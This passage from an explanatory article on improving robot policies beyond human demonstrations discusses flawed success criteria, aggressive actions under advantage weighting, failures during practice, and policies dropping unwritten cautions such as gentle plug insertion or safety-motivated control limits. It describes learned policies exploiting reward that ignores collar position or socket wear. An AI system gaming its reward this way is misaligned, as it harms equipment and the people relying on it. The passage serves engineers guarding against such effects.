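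RECAP similarly depends on its labels. A policy that folds a shirt with the collar facing down gets full credit unless the success criterion covers the collar position. The 97% result shows that changing the criterion can change the behaviour, but someone first has to notice the fault.

Pushing too hard towards high advantage can also cause problems. Amin and colleagues warn that a standard technique for strengthening the "positive" input can drive a policy to the most extreme actions it has learned, which makes its movements aggressive. They instead raise the threshold for calling an action positive.

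### Damage during practice

A demonstrator can usually avoid dropping a phone or jamming a plug, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes. *WCM* (2026) cites the risk of damaging the arm or its motors as a reason to avoid methods that constantly need new attempts. Its experiments used hardware limits and algorithms that can reuse old data.

Xu and colleagues found that two methods with similar final results can differ in how often they fail during training. When they stopped giving the small network the large model's proposed action as an input, it eventually learned to plug in the cable just as well. But the robot drifted further from sensible behaviour early in training, sometimes acted in degenerate ways, and failed significantly more often. Final success rates don't measure this difference, so teams working with fragile equipment should also record failures,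 collisions and human takeovers during training.

Staying close to the demonstrations reduces this risk but limits what the robot can discover. RECAP explores mainly through randomness in its policy and human corrections. If neither produces a better action, there is no better action for the value model to label.

### Losing cautions that nobody wrote down

People often avoid harm without saying so. An operator may push a plug gently to protect the socket, and a cloned policy will usually be gentle too, even though no engineer penalized wear on the socket. A reward for speed and success creates an incentive to be less careful.

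Suppose demonstrators push hard 0.1% of the time, and pushing hard saves 2 seconds compared with pushing gently. With advantage weighting, the new policy pushes hard 0.7% of the time at k = 1 and 96% of the time at k = 5. The recordings strongly suggest that people prefer to push gently, but the reward penalizes gentle pushing for taking longer.

Xu and colleagues' robot learned to press and wiggle a plug in a way that nobody had demonstrated. This may be harmless, and a person might do the same with a cable that is hard to plug in. But the researchers judged the attempts by success and speed, so the results do not show whether the technique wears out the socket faster.

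In Li and colleagues' maze experiment, every action the trained policy took was outside the range available to the demonstrators. The researchers wanted this, because they had limited the demonstrators' actions to imitate a restrictive interface. They also note that real operators may use restricted controls for safety and reliability. A method that learns only from progress towards the goal cannot distinguish limits imposed by a poor interface from limits chosen for safety.

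Engineers can keep a known limit by enforcing it separately, for example with a maximum force that the policy cannot override. For limits they may not know about, they can look for actions that are common in the new policy but rare in the demonstrations, and ask the operators why they avoided them. If the operators avoided an action because the joystick made it awkward, the robot can keep using it. If they were protecting the socket, the engineers need to add a penalty for socket damage to the reward before the robot practises further.
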